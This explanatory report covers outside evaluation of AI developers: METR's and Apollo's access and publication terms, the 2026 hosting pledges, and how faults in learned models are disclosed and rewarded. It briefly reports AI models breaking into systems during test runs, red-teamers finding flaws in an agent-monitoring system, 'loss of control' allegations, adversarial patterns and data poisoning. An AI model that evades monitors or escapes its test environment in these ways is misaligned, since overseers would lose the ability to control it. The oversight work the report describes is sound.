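A developer's own security team can see the weights, the training data and the logs, but it may not look in the right place. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models, for example, missed one. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had successfully done the same at Anthropic in March. Even a careful internal team can miss vulnerabilities, because it has to close every gap and an attacker needs only one. These results suggest that a few weeks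 of outside work are worth paying for.

Contractors see how troops use a product and can repair it quickly, as Palantir did with Maven after the Minab strike. But the knowledge tends to stay with the contractor. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that because Palantir owns Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, the military has less incentive to develop the skills to understand the system's risks.

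### Evaluators who depend on access

METR's early work shows how little an outside evaluator could once do. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that nobody should describe METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings, and nobody formally expected the developers to act on them. There was also a practical obstacle. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, apparently involved in the work, explained that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep a model running for METR. The commenter proposed that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it.

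By early 2026 the access was much better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Access to models is now a bigger difficulty for METR than money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and METR's *Featured Research* explains that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. But METR can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and a company that disliked one report could offer less access for the next.

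Evaluators have sometimes influenced developers even on these terms. When METR reviewed OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, OpenAI published which recommendations it had applied and why. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) discloses that OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft. The edit didn't change METR's conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence of how OpenAI had responded to one recommendation.

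An evaluator with access to several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, such as restricting which transcripts each researcher can read.

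### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

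Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from those quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

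| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo |
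| Publication | No veto on findings about risk, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What readers learn about the limits | METR can publicly dispute redactions without revealing what they hide | Apollo can explain what it couldn't assess and how redactions affect its conclusions |

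Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This is useful, but readers would still not know what the employee had told Apollo.

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that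 OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would cover less than METR had proposed. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent company has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz similarly finds that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. Before it signed the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. The public can't tell who is right, but staff who believe the two men may keep quiet even if the contract allows them to talk.

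Anthropic's arrangement also has weaknesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate, but the first evaluator it named, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. Faculty and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also have weaker publication rights than METR for now. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, where SecureBio started, need the company's approval to publish.

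Anthropic compares its hosted evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic. Rough arithmetic supports him. At ten minutes per run, six people would need about two and a half years to read the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched for break-ins. Six of those runs were harmful. If the evaluators read 10,000 runs chosen at random, which would take about two months, they would have only a 36 percent chance of seeing any of those six. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on automated searches.

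The clearest change so far is in the right to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms, which let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft to avoid it. METR's hosted team doesn't face a veto. It is still unknown whether hosted evaluators will find more, or make the companies act on what they find. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027.

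### Reporting a fault that has no patch

Hosted evaluators examine what their agreements allow, but anyone can find a fault by accident. Suppose a student discovers that strips of tape on a truck's roof hide it from a vehicle detector. If this were a flaw in ordinary software, she would report it privately to the maker and publish it once the maker had time to write a patch, a small correction to the code. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If the flaw affected several makers, a coordinator such as the Software Engineering Institute could bring them together.

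*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why this procedure fits learned models badly. A vulnerability may have no patch. The winner of one competition to protect image classifiers used additional training on more than a billion images, but its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. A defence against patterns that hide tanks may also make it easier for an enemy to trick the model into detecting tanks where there are none.

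Even a fix that works can cost too much. OpenAI once decided not to retrain GPT-3 to correct a bug because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Developers now release models every few months, so they can include some corrections in training they have already planned, but a small contractor may not train models on a regular schedule.

Learned systems also differ from user to user. If each army unit fine-tunes the detector on pictures of its own terrain, the tape may fool one unit's copy and not another's. A unit could look up its version number to see whether a flaw affects ordinary software, but it has to test a tailored detector with the tape itself. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want reports to include a working attack. They consider this less risky than publishing an attack on ordinary software, because a pattern painted on a missile launcher may fail if one frame from an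 awkward angle reveals the target. That judgement dates from March 2022 and applies better to painted patterns than to prompt injection, which doesn't depend on how a camera sees the target.

It is also unclear who should receive the student's report. The weakness might come from the public base model, the purchased labels or the contractor's fine-tuning, and the army chose the score threshold. Lohn and Hoffman recommend telling users as well as makers, because users can respond without a patch, for example by adding an independent sensor. But they note that the British government does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw brings no security benefit. By the same logic, users of most learned models might never hear about known weaknesses.

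### Rewards and shared warnings

Many software companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Paying for every mistake would make no sense for a detector that misses one truck in ten, because anyone with enough pictures could keep collecting rewards. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a reported flaw in a learned model has to be statistically valid, which gives a better rule for rewards. Suppose a student tests whether a pattern of tape hides trucks from the detector, using ten trucks on separate flights. If the tape had no effect, the detector would miss five or more of them in only about one such test in 600. But if she tried a hundred useless patterns and reported the best, she would have a 15 percent chance of a result that good. The company should therefore repeat her test on new trucks before it pays.

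Researchers also need permission to look for faults. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for companies, warns that suppliers' terms of service can deter them by prohibiting reverse engineering or automated data collection. It wants suppliers to set clear limits and protect anyone who stays within them from legal action. Bugcrowd would profit from this, but the advice is sound, because a researcher threatened with a lawsuit will probably not report to that supplier again. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI suppliers differ greatly in whether and how they acknowledge faults specific to AI, and cites a case study in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report.

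The existing catalogues leave gaps. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that CVE has no place for a backdoored model or poisoned data set, because it records vulnerabilities, not malicious components. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed the AI-ISAC, a centre through which organisations could warn one another about AI threats, as similar centres do in other industries. Such warnings can be useful, as when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own models. Companies are less likely to share near misses that nobody outside has noticed, because doing so can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Removing companies' names from reports would reduce that risk but make the reports harder to check.

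### Careers, money and demand

Someone has to keep these catalogues, test sets and programs working, but researchers get little career credit for doing so. A young researcher can build a reputation on a new defence but not on keeping somebody else's running for five years. That may be one reason Sharma and colleagues found the code for so many published defences missing or broken. Even CVE, which security teams around the world rely on, came within a day of losing its government contract in April 2025.

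Funders could pay for maintenance directly and count careful replications as results that justify a salary. The 2026 challenge to reproduce ICML papers showed that many people are willing to volunteer. But the most useful replications can take months, and a summer challenge that awards points doesn't employ anyone to do them.

Buyers can create the jobs by requiring tests. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* asked Congress for explicit test standards in military procurement, so that careful suppliers wouldn't lose contracts to rivals who cut corners. If every bid for the vehicle detector had to include a test by an approved outside laboratory, laboratories would hire testers and universities would have a reason to train them. The standard would have to specify independent trials and new images, or suppliers would look for the most lenient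 laboratory. Congress has so far concentrated on security instead, as in Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorization act, which Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls "an important first".

Liability can also create demand for outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week the company announced its hosted assessors. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control". A company facing such a suit has good reason to want an outsider's report that its safeguards work, but also to keep a damaging report out of court. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, but it had also suffered months of bad publicity, so it is hard to tell which pressure changed its behaviour.

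### Outsiders without secret data

Military officers can object that a university laboratory will never see images of real targets, because the army can't share them. A laboratory that has tested the detector only on public footage can't tell a commander how often the detector will fail in the next war.

Some outsiders can work with classified information. The federally funded centres already employ cleared staff, and Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) describes a section of the 2026 act that lets the Secretary of Defense set up an institute for national security and defence AI. But cleared staff can't publish most of what they find, so other researchers can't check it and students can't learn from it. Agencies can reduce this loss by writing classified and unclassified versions of their advice. Section 6601 of the same act requires the National Security Agency to work with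 outside bodies on guidance against theft and sabotage of AI systems, and lets it issue the guidance in either form, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

Stand-in tasks let many more people take part. A university could compare 20 detectors on public drone images, and the army could then run five of them on its secret images. It would be encouraging if the five ranked in the same order on both sets, because unrelated rankings would match only once in 120 times. The army could then use the public ranking to choose which other detectors to test on its secret images, but it could not rely on the public error rates. The ranking also might not hold against an enemy who has studied the public images to learn how to hide.

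An expert reserve would give the army people who understand both civilian engineering and the military. Engineers at universities and companies would get clearances in advance, train with a test team for a few weeks a year and join it when a new model arrives or a war begins. But the people with the most relevant skills often work for the suppliers. When the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in 2025, they included senior staff from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI. A reservist from Palantir shouldn't test Maven, his own company's product, and one who tests a rival's product would learn secrets valuable to his employer. Academics have fewer such conflicts, but some consult for the same companies, so the army would have to ask each of them about that work before handing over the images.
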